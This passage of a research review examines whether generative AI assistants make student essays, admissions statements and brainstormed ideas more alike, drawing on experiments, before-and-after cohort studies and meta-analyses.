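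An edit can move all essays in the same direction without bringing them closer together. For example, Ana's and Ben's essays on school uniforms began at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If an edit gives both the same formal tone and moves them to (2, 1) and (1, 2), they are as far apart as before, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8 because both arrows now point partly towards the new tone. A teacher who cares about arguments might not mind this kind of convergence, but one who wants students to develop their own voices would.

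The models removed some of what made the essays personal. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas the students' own revisions changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Any student could write an impersonal sentence about road safety, unlike a story about a relative's car accident.

### When writers decide how much to use

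In a separate study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 adults in the US to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who wrote most of their text themselves and used the model mainly for information or advice. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o classified the essays, and the share it classed as neutral on the question was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI.

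The heavy users' essays also formed a tight cluster on a map of embeddings, while the light users' essays were about as spread out as those written without AI. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. A school that surveyed its students' satisfaction might therefore miss the change.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of heavy use, because people chose how much to rely on the model. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them, and would have written a neutral essay anyway. With only 27 heavy users, a few essays would also change the percentage considerably. The experiment randomized access to AI, so the sound comparison is between all 55 people who had access and the 45 who didn't.

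Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, made that comparison with students in an experiment closer to ordinary coursework. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write about 500 words on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the lab sessions were allowed to use AI and given a ChatGPT account, and about 70% of them used it. Essays from these sessions scored 0.34 standard deviations higher for quality than those from the other sessions, and the share of text that a detector classed as AI-generated was 22 percentage points higher.

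Even so, the essays written with AI were practically no more alike. Average similarity between essays on the same topic and question was 0.788 without AI and 0.003 higher with it. A week later, when all the students wrote another essay on the topic without AI, there was again practically no difference in similarity.

Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essay questions leave room for many valid answers. This doesn't explain why Padmakumar and He found convergence on questions that were at least as open. The assignment seems a likelier explanation for Contractor and Reyes's result. Every student received the same introductory reading of about 1,300 words, and one of the questions named the three barriers to carbon capture that the essay should analyse. Students without AI were therefore already writing similar essays, which left less variety for AI to reduce.

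The way students used ChatGPT probably mattered too. In their logs, 56% of those with access asked it to explain concepts, while only 29% asked it to draft text. The group average could hide convergence among those who had it write the essay. Still, this is the best evidence here about students who could choose how to use an assistant, and it suggests that a shared assistant need not make factual assignments more uniform.

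### Autocomplete across two countries

Autocomplete gives writers less choice, because it offers text before they ask for any. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested it with 60 people in India and 58 in the US. They all wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then emailed their boss to ask for two weeks' leave, as a writing exercise. While writing, 65 participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused for a tenth of a second.

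The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same task was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American texts than they brought American texts to unaided Indian ones, although both effects were small. Indian writers took 53% of their text from the model, compared with 42% for Americans.

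Agarwal and colleagues treated overlapping pairs of texts as independent, which overstates the statistical significance of their results. They also trained a simple program to guess from a text's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of texts written with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%. The emails were about leave and had no national dish or festival that could identify the writer, so the suggestions must have affected the style or the reasons people gave.

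The content changed as well. Without suggestions, an Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. A text written with suggestions also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but ended with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three Indian participants chose sushi with suggestions, and none did without them. These numbers are too small to establish that the suggestions changed what people chose, but the difference is in the expected direction.

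Adults wrote about their own lives in these tasks, which makes the tasks closer to a personal statement or reflective journal than to most university assignments. In a class with students from several countries, though, an assistant can reduce variety by making the national groups' writing more similar, even if students from the same country still differ from one another as much as before.

### Raised floor or lost variety?

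When weak writers improve more than strong ones, the differences between them shrink, which is what most teachers hope for. Whether this should count as a loss depends on whether some values of the measured feature are better than others, and on what happens to the strongest essays.

Cohesion fits the hopeful reading best. In Inoshita and colleagues' experiment, the least cohesive third gained 1.98 points, and the most cohesive third still gained 0.63. Few readers would prefer the more disconnected paragraphs. Under the vague prompt, argument depth also rose on average and varied less, which looks similarly hopeful as long as the added reasoning wasn't the same in every essay.

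Structural originality is harder to judge. Its average score rose under all three prompts. Under the vague prompt, the 505 essays with the lowest possible score rose from 1.00 to an average of 1.72, but the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05. Only about one essay in forty was in that top group, so a typical class would have had one at most, and the class average would not have shown the drop in its score. The ratings also compare each essay with a standard layout, not with the other essays in the class. If the model gives every essay the same unusual layout, all of them can score as more original while the class becomes more uniform.

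Convergence on other features reduces variety without improving skill. A neutral essay about money and happiness isn't better than one that takes a side, and Christmas isn't a better favourite festival than Diwali. The same is probably true of the leave emails, where a direct American style may even be worse for someone whose boss expects formality.

The vocabulary results in the study by Agarwal and colleagues fit both readings. Without suggestions, Indian writers used a smaller share of different words in each text than Americans did. Suggestions made each Indian text more varied and removed this difference between the groups. If the new words were useful and the writers learned them, that is a gain in skill. But correcting errors can't account for the wider convergence, because grammatical mistakes fell by a similar amount in both countries and the fall among Indians wasn't statistically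 significant.

Students may not learn to write better even when AI clearly improves their text. A student who leaves the connecting of paragraphs to the assistant doesn't practise it, so Inoshita and colleagues seem mistaken to suggest that teachers can safely allow AI in assignments meant to practise cohesion because convergence on cohesion does little harm. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, organization improved more than any other feature while AI was available, by 0.31 standard deviations. In the essays written a week later without AI, it improved least, by 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Style and clarity improved by 0.29 with AI and 0.27 a week later without it. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two features differ, but they are a reason not to assume that a student who produces a better-organised essay with AI has learned to organise one.

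The levelling also hides which students need help. On GPT-5's scores, students from the least and the most cohesive thirds would hand in work that looked equally well connected. A teacher would have to see something they wrote without the assistant to find out which of them need to practise linking paragraphs.

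## Real student cohorts before and after ChatGPT

Universities keep essays and reports that students submitted before ChatGPT's release, along with work that later students wrote for the same purpose. Researchers can compare the two sets across far more students than any experiment could include, and the writing had real consequences for those who wrote it. However, nobody recorded which later students used AI.

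Detection software gives a rough estimate of how many students use AI to write. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy through a commercial detector. It flagged virtually none of the essays from before ChatGPT. In the 2025 admissions cycle, it classed at least one of the five essays as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited AI. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI*, found no AI writing in US science and engineering doctoral dissertations from before 2023, but detected it in 29% of those filed in 2026.

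Partial use matters because similarity is measured between pairs of essays. If a share p of a class uses AI, both writers used it in only p² of the pairs.

| Share of the class using AI | Pairs where both used it | Pairs where one did | Pairs where neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 8% | 41% | 50% |
| 56% | 31% | 49% | 19% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |

If two AI-assisted essays are on average 0.10 more similar than two unaided ones, and pairs with one of each are no more similar than before, mean similarity across the class rises by only 0.008 when 29% of students use AI and by 0.031 when 56% do. If those mixed pairs instead become 0.02 less similar, the rise at 29% disappears. A before-and-after study estimates how ChatGPT's release changed a whole population, which is what an admissions office would want to know. But the change across the population can be small even when the essays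 of students who used AI have converged strongly.

Researchers also have to estimate what the later essays would have looked like without ChatGPT. They usually extend the trend from earlier years, so they need several years of texts from before the release and some reason to think nothing else changed at the same time.

### More varied words, more similar ideas

Applicants to US colleges write personal statements about their own lives, so their essays should differ more than most coursework does. The largest study of these essays has grown through several versions. The first version of *Impersonal Statements* was preregistered and compared essays that 83,160 applicants wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. A later version covered more than 160,000 essays in two natural experiments and added a controlled experiment. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*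 then extended the work to 372,793 applicants at four US universities. The newest version, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, has three controlled experiments.

The researchers measured variety in the words of each essay, in the ideas its sentences expressed, and in themes across essays. After ChatGPT's release, the words became more varied, but the sentences within an essay became more alike in meaning, and so did the essays themselves. For example, an applicant might call a knee injury a setback, then a crucible and finally a metamorphosis, making the same point about growing through hardship each time. Another applicant might make that point about moving house.

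Only the comparison between whole essays measures how similar different people's work is. If the sentences within one essay are closer in meaning, the essay may be staying on topic, which many teachers would consider an improvement.

The team's abstracts give the direction of these changes but not their size. In a sample of 372,793, a tiny change could be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that admissions officers now see much less variety than in 2021.

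To check whether ideas were already converging before ChatGPT, the researchers used an event-time analysis, which arranges the essays by how long before or after the release applicants wrote them. They concluded that neither an earlier trend nor the pandemic explained the change.

These checks can't rule out the effects of other events that coincided with ChatGPT's arrival. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, but allowed universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a study of 81,663 applications to a selective US university, lists responses to this ruling among the changes that could have affected its comparison. The ruling may have led many applicants from racial minorities to write about the same subject in the first full admissions cycle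 with ChatGPT. That would look like homogenization, and it would be strongest in some of the groups where Moon and colleagues found the strongest effect. But the ruling wouldn't easily explain why vocabulary became more varied, or why the pattern was also pronounced among linguistic minorities.

The controlled experiments make AI a more likely cause. Students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Both methods increased the variety of words and reduced the variety of ideas, though revised essays stayed more distinct than newly generated ones. AI can therefore produce the pattern the researchers saw in the applicant pool, but its share of the change depends on how many applicants used it and for what.

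Readers might not notice the loss. Raters judged essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, and the essays' more varied wording explained the higher ratings, even when raters considered many essays together. In human writing, varied words tend to go with varied ideas, so readers can reasonably treat varied vocabulary as a sign of originality. Moon and colleagues found that this association weakened or reversed in AI text.

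In an earlier study from the same group, *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 admissions essays and measured how many new ideas each further essay added to a collection, which they call the diversity growth rate. If thirty essays on leadership already mention sports teams, school plays and younger siblings, another about captaining a football team adds little, however well written. Essays by people added more new ideas than essays by GPT-4, and changing the prompts and the model's settings didn't remove the difference. In *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity*, Rebecca Winthrop, who studies education at the Brookings Institution, writes that human essays added up to eight times as many new ideas.

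The gap in variety widened as the collection grew, so a university reading thousands of essays could lose more variety than a teacher reading twelve would notice. But GPT-4 wrote its essays without working from student drafts, so the comparison comes closest to a class in which everyone submits the assistant's work unchanged.

### Whose writing the essays come to resemble

*Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 150,000 essays by applicants to the University of California and a private university's engineering school with over 25,000 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for the same questions. The comparison used features such as counts of verbs, punctuation and words associated with analytical thinking. The AI essays varied less on individual features than the applicants' essays did. They were closest in style to essays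 by applicants from more privileged backgrounds, such as those who had college-educated parents or lived in wealthier areas.

Alvero and colleagues also conclude that the AI essays most resembled those by men, but this result is less clear than the one for social class. The AI style was closer to men's on the features where men and women differed most. When the researchers analysed several features together, or looked only at applicants from public schools, the AI style was more likely to be closer to women's.

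This suggests one reason why ideas converged most among applicants outside the racial and linguistic mainstream. If an assistant moves everyone towards one style and a familiar set of themes, the writing of those who start furthest away will change most. A simpler explanation is that these applicants use AI more. In the 2025 cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, the detector flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI use also rose more among applicants who had received a fee waiver because of financial need. If minority students converge because they use AI more, a shared licence that gives everybody the same access might narrow the gap between groups. But if they converge because the assistant's writing is less like theirs than like other students', their writing would still change most under equal use.

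Lee and colleagues also found that surface features of essays, including word length, reading difficulty and range of vocabulary, converged after 2023. The changes were largest among applicants with fee waivers and those the university rejected. Groups can converge when one group's vocabulary grows richer and catches up with another's, as in the autocomplete experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where Indian writers' vocabulary became as varied as Americans'.

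### Ten years of reports from Warwick

Admissions essays come from people who have mostly never met one another. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, a study led by Matthew Mak at the University of Warwick in the UK, examines writing closer to ordinary coursework. It covers 4,820 research reports, about 17 million words, by 2,000 psychology undergraduates between 2016 and 2025. As in the first admissions study, the researchers registered their analyses in advance.

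*Positive & Polished*, a December 2025 summary from the University of Warwick, found that after ChatGPT's release, student reports became more formal, used a wider vocabulary and sounded more positive regardless of their content. Words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common until 2024, but their use fell sharply in 2025. The researchers suspect that students had begun to hide signs of AI use. Grades and examiners' feedback showed no corresponding change.

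The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite reports from before its release, and the tone and style shifted in much the same way as in the later cohorts. This makes AI a plausible cause, especially given the rise and fall of "delve", which a gradual change in teaching would be unlikely to produce. This evidence doesn't show how many students used ChatGPT or whether they had it rewrite whole reports.

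All these results describe the average report, so they don't show whether students' reports became more like each other. Mak raises the homogenization of students' voices as a concern. The researchers could test this with the texts they have by measuring how similar reports on the same assignment are within each year, then checking whether average similarity rose after 2022 by more than the earlier trend would predict. This would be a better test for a shared course than the admissions studies, since classmates have the same lectures and reading.

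The stable grades are also inconclusive. Examiners may expect more polished prose once most students produce it, so better writing could earn the same mark. Isley and colleagues applied fixed criteria to all six years of admissions essays and found that quality improved, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. Their grader was a language model, but they calibrated it against admissions officers' ratings, and its scores correlated with those ratings at 0.70. Warwick's examiners may also have given more weight to reasoning and interpretation, which improve less when an assistant only polishes the prose.

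### Stories, news and research abstracts

Research outside education does measure how much texts differ from each other over time. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts. Nearly nine in ten were Reddit stories, local news from the site Patch or abstracts of computer science papers, so most of the evidence doesn't come from students' coursework. The researchers scored each text's writing complexity and tracked the variance of those scores month by month from 2018.

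The variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. In local news, it dropped immediately. In Reddit stories, it did not clearly change at the release but declined afterwards. In research abstracts, it was already falling before the release and then fell nearly three times as fast. Simply comparing averages before and after the release would have meant attributing some of that earlier decline to ChatGPT.

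The researchers also tested whether changes in the share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance. They did for stories and abstracts, but not for local news, the only collection with a sudden drop in variance. It seems unlikely that enough local reporters adopted ChatGPT in its first month to cause that drop, so something else may have changed at Patch. The evidence for Reddit is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a 20-month lag with only two years of data since ChatGPT's release.

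They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, much as Inoshita and colleagues did with student essays. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. The variance fell most when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But Llama 3's grammar edits to abstracts increased it from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

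The rewriting mostly preserved the texts' meaning. Across all the collections, 87% of the new versions scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. A version that reversed one claim could still score that high, but the scores suggest that the models changed style much more than content. Light polishing is therefore unlikely to explain why ideas converged in the admissions essays. If AI caused that convergence, applicants probably also let it help them choose what to say, or asked for revisions that went well beyond polishing.

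Even polishing removed some of what distinguished the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' characteristics from human-written texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for predicting an author's age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The programs also classified authors as older or male more often. A teacher who relies on a familiar voice to recognise a student's own work would lose some of that evidence.

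### One assistant, or AI in general?

None of the before-and-after studies can identify the effect of sharing one assistant, because the applicants and students could have used ChatGPT, a rival or several tools. The convergence may come from the tendencies of one popular model, or from the similarities between models that Jiang and colleagues found. Sourati and colleagues could use their rewritten texts to examine this for style, comparing the variance when one model rewrites all the texts with the variance when each of the three models rewrites a third of them.

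Students may also write more like AI without using it. The commentary *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (Schneier on Security, 2026) suggests that talking with chatbots and reading their text may narrow people's own language. A student could pick up an AI phrase from a website or a classmate's essay, and a before-and-after comparison would count it the same as copied text. Banning the assistant from an assignment would stop students copying from it but wouldn't undo habits they had already acquired. If handwritten answers to comparable questions in supervised exams became more alike after 2022, AI use during the exam couldn't be the reason.

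Changes in who applies also make these comparisons harder to interpret. Isley and colleagues found that essay quality still improved after they controlled for the strength of applicants, so a change in the applicant pool is unlikely to explain that result. It could still affect how similar applicants' ideas are, which they didn't measure. Lee and colleagues found that differences in admission between richer and poorer applicants had already shifted in 2022, before ChatGPT, probably because universities had made admissions tests optional during the pandemic. A similar shift in who applied could change the range of experiences that applicants write about. At Warwick, the students all studied psychology, but lecturers, assignments and marking guidance could have changed over the ten years.

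A university that adopts a shared licence partway through a series of assignments could provide a clearer comparison. California State University's students, for example, could already use ChatGPT and its rivals before the university bought its licence. Researchers could compare changes in the similarity of coursework there with changes at comparable universities that bought no licence. Students at all of these universities would have had access to AI throughout, so any extra convergence at California State would be better evidence of the shared assistant's effect. Researchers would need to know which students used the licensed version, because many never activated their accounts.

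## Ideas: brainstorming and stories with AI suggestions

People who use AI for creative tasks generally produce work that is somewhat more alike than the work of people who work alone. De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies of brainstorming, writing and visual art in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026). Their conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If similarity scores with and without AI follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from AI-assisted work would be higher than a random score from unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

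Studies that find no effect often stay unpublished, which can inflate an average like this, but de Rooij and Biskjaer concluded that publication bias didn't explain their result. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence that the effect differed between the open-ended exercises, writing and visual art.

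Two experiments with students don't fit this pattern well. Contractor and Reyes's essay questions and the Bocconi shop task were both defined problems, but AI made the students' answers hardly any more alike.

Only a few of the 19 studies look at real settings, for example by comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These also show a small fall in variety, and a few others suggest that the effect may persist after people stop using AI. All 19 compare work done with AI to work done without it, so a school can't use the average to judge whether sharing one assistant is worse than using several.

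### Why an earlier estimate was larger

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) estimated that AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Under the same bell-curve assumption, a randomly chosen AI-assisted score would show less diversity than a randomly chosen unassisted score about 73% of the time.

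That estimate comes from only six comparisons in four studies, with 1,017 participants. Without one outlying result, the average falls to 0.66. One of the four studies, which covered 59 people and 60 models, may not belong with the others, and Holzner and colleagues left it out of their estimate of whether AI help makes people more creative. If it compares stories by people with stories that models wrote alone, it probably exaggerates the effect of assistance. Participants in the other three studies produced stories, business ideas or research proposals, while de Rooij and Biskjaer also included open-ended exercises, where the effect is weaker.

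The effect size can also depend on what researchers count as one observation. Suppose AI raises the similarity of a set of texts by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If the similarities of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If researchers first average each text's similarity to all the others, those averages vary less, perhaps with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the effect for the same texts becomes 0.5.

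The newer average is the better guide because it draws on nearly five times as many studies. Holzner and colleagues also had too few results on diversity to test for publication bias.

### Stories that start from an AI idea

Two of the six comparisons come from an experiment that Doshi and Hauser (2024) describe in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A randomly chosen group had no AI. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, some only once and some up to five times, and 88% asked at least once. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

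Writers who could get five ideas from AI received ratings 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than writers without AI. Usefulness here meant how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. But the stories also moved closer to the average story in their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 points with five, so the extra ideas did little to restore variety. Each shift is roughly a tenth of the gap between the least and most typical stories in the group without AI.

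Doshi and Hauser attribute the convergence to anchoring, which Bhat and colleagues also saw in their interviews. Doshi and Hauser compared each story written with AI to the AI idea its writer had received, and each story written without AI to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. The stories written with AI were about 5% more similar to the ideas they were compared with.

### Why one student wouldn't notice

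*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) is small but helps to explain where the sameness arises. Its 33 participants, about a third of them students, had eight minutes per question to list as many ideas as they could. The questions included how to make a jigsaw puzzle more engaging and what would happen if gravity became very weak. Each participant used ChatGPT for half of the questions and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with creative prompts such as "Turn it upside down", for the other half.

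Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, but the ideas within each person's list were not. People also produced more ideas with ChatGPT, covered more categories and added more detail, although they felt less responsible for the results. A student looking over such a list would have no reason to think it narrow, and would notice the similarity only if someone compared it with classmates' lists.

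The comparison with the cards is useful because students without AI usually have some other help. It suggests that some creative aids make people converge more than others. However, the cards only suggest a way of thinking, while ChatGPT offers finished ideas, so we can't tell from the study whether a printed list of sample ideas would have had the same effect as ChatGPT.

### Nine castles with the same name

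When people were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine who used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, reanalysed this and other tasks from experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, 94% of the toy ideas from people with ChatGPT shared concepts with others, while each idea from people without it was unique.

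Across five experiments, ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 37 separate results would be, because the nine comparisons in each experiment must reuse many of the same ideas. The brick-and-fan task may also be close to a worst case, since the question supplied two unusual objects and the model only had to find an obvious way to combine them.

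Lee and Chung originally asked whether ChatGPT improves each person's idea, and the reanalysis doesn't contradict their finding that it does. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reproduced Lee and Chung's main results from the original data, with gains in rated creativity of between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, cite a 2025 publication by Lee and Chung to support the point that AI's effect on the variety of ideas across people needs more research.

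These experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied product ideas than older ones, but still less varied ideas than people do. A class repeating the toy task today might therefore get fewer identical castles, but its ideas would probably still converge somewhat.

### When writers supply the idea themselves

An experiment from March 2026 tested help with finding an idea separately from help with developing it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever taken, and to explain briefly why each metaphor fitted. Some people worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. Another group thought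 of their own metaphor before GPT-4o suggested five explanations for it. About half of the participants were native English speakers.

The table shows the metaphors' average similarity to the centre of their group, which is the average embedding of the other metaphors on the same subject.

| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Suggested metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
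| Suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but their similarity hardly changed when people thought of their own. Squaring these figures gives roughly the mean pairwise similarity, which rose from about 0.17 to 0.21 with AI suggestions. The total variance so fell by about 5%, a much smaller effect than one might expect from the nine castles.

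But when Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, even the answers from people who had thought of their own metaphor were more alike than those written without AI, and at least as alike as those from people who had received AI metaphors. An essay consists mostly of explanation, so students who choose their own thesis and then let the assistant develop it may still hand in similar essays.

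Without AI, non-native speakers wrote the most varied metaphors, but their lead over native speakers shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 when AI supplied the ideas. This change could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI reduces variety more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Non-native speakers could also work with the AI in their own language and have it translate their answers, and 84 of 228 did. Their metaphors were the most varied on average, which is encouraging for classes with many international students, but these 84 people may have differed from the others to begin with.

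### An experiment in which AI ideas added variety

The strongest result in the other direction comes from a larger experiment in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), which collected 3,414 ideas from 844 people in 48 countries. Participants suggested a creative use for a tyre, a shoe, a bottle, a table or a pair of trousers. Before answering, they ranked six example ideas by creativity. In the comparison group, all the examples came from people, mostly earlier participants in the same group. In the other groups, some or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label.

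People who saw many AI examples produced a more varied set of ideas. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 50 ideas, and about 65% of the time, the samples from the groups with many AI examples were more varied than those from the comparison group. Seeing only a few AI examples made little or no difference. The ideas were no more or less creative on average, as scored by a program trained on human ratings.

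The experiment differs from Doshi and Hauser's in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Doshi and Hauser | Ashkinaze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An eight-sentence story | One creative use for an object |
| What AI supplied | Three-sentence ideas, on request | Ideas of about four words, mixed with other people's |
| What the comparison group saw | No examples | Six ideas from other people |
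| Measure | Similarity to the average of the group | Distance between pairs of ideas |
| Effect of AI | More alike | More varied |

The measure is unlikely to explain the difference, because Ashkinaze and colleagues got similar results when they measured distance from the group average. Copying may have mattered more. Participants were free to repeat an example, but a four-word idea in a list leaves most of the thinking to the reader, whereas a three-sentence story idea already supplies much of an eight-sentence story.

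The results probably differ mainly because the comparison groups saw different things. In one experiment, participants passed their ideas along chains of 20 people. In the comparison group, the distance between ideas fell by an average of 0.39 points per step on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points over the whole chain. When participants saw many AI examples, the distance stayed level or rose slightly. ChatGPT had produced those examples without access to people's earlier ideas, so they interrupted the group's drift towards a few themes. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people without AI never saw each other's work, so they had no such drift to interrupt.

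This is a real benefit, but it may have little to do with AI. People who saw more AI examples also saw fewer ideas from their own chain. Fresh ideas from people outside the chain might have worked just as well, but no group in the experiment received them. The evidence for the overall difference in variety is also weaker than the researchers' tests suggest, because their samples of 50 repeatedly reused the same ideas. The evidence that variety changed at different rates doesn't have that problem, but it is only moderately strong (p = 0.02 and 0.03).

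Still, the result matters because students do see each other's ideas. If the first two speakers in a seminar propose similar projects, unrelated suggestions from an AI could widen the discussion. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) also found an advantage for groups that combined people with AI agents, although better performance in a search doesn't necessarily mean more varied ideas. Both experiments differ from a class in which every student asks the assistant privately and builds an assignment on the answer. That class is closer to Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where the evidence points towards convergence.

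### Why students gain while the class loses range

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. A student gets the whole benefit of a better story, while the loss of variety is spread across the class. If one student in a class of 30 works without the assistant, she gives up the higher mark but changes how similar the stories are in only 29 of the 435 pairs, or less than 7%. The class stays nearly as uniform unless many classmates do the same.

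The less creative writers benefited most. Before the story task, Doshi and Hauser tested their writers' creativity by asking them to list ten words as different from each other as possible. Those who scored low gained up to 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness from AI ideas, enough to catch up with the high scorers. The high scorers gained almost nothing, though they asked for AI ideas just as often. If their stories also moved towards the average, the group lost variety without getting better stories from them.

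In Dong and Yakura's experiment, too, AI-generated metaphors raised ratings for novelty and surprise most among the weakest answers. Native speakers who thought of their own metaphor and had help only with the explanation still got higher ratings, but non-native speakers didn't. A rule against asking AI for ideas would protect the variety of the class's work, but it would make non-native speakers' results somewhat worse. A teacher who introduced such a rule would need to offer them another kind of help.

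The size of the average gain is uncertain. Holzner and colleagues found that AI raised creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations overall, by 0.65 among the general public, and not at all among academic participants. University students may therefore gain less than the experiments with online volunteers suggest.

Marking could also give students a reason to look for less common ideas. Doshi and Hauser's readers saw only six stories each, so a common idea could still seem fresh to them. A teacher who reads thirty toy designs will notice if nine are called Build-a-Breeze Castle, and may mark the repeats down. This works only if the teacher can see the repetition, which varied wording can hide, as in the admissions essays that Moon and colleagues studied.

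### When a class needs range

Convergence does little harm in some assignments, such as balancing chemical equations, where every student should reach the same answer. Variety matters when the class will use the whole set of ideas, for example to choose one for a joint project, divide a research topic among students or discuss competing interpretations of a novel.

Choosing the best idea is the easiest case to analyse. Terwiesch and colleagues explain that its quality depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. A bad idea costs little because the group can discard it, so a wide spread is an advantage. Similar ideas weaken this advantage because they tend to succeed or fail together. In a simple model with normally distributed quality, the expected quality of the best idea is:

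best = m + s × √(1 − r) × cₙ

Here m is the mean and s the standard deviation of idea quality, and r is the correlation between the quality of one idea and that of another. The number cₙ grows with the size of the group, from about 0.56 for two ideas to 2.04 for thirty and 2.88 for three hundred.

The table shows how strongly the ideas of students using AI must be correlated before the best one is no better than it would have been without AI. This assumes that AI raises average quality by 0.27 standard deviations, as in Holzner and colleagues' overall estimate, and that students' ideas would be unrelated without AI.

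| Number of ideas | Correlation that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.18 |

Two students working together can still benefit from AI suggestions even if their ideas become very similar. A year group of 300 loses the benefit at a much lower correlation between ideas, because a large group gets more of its advantage from having many different attempts. Nobody has measured this correlation in a class, so the table shows only how the trade-off changes with group size.

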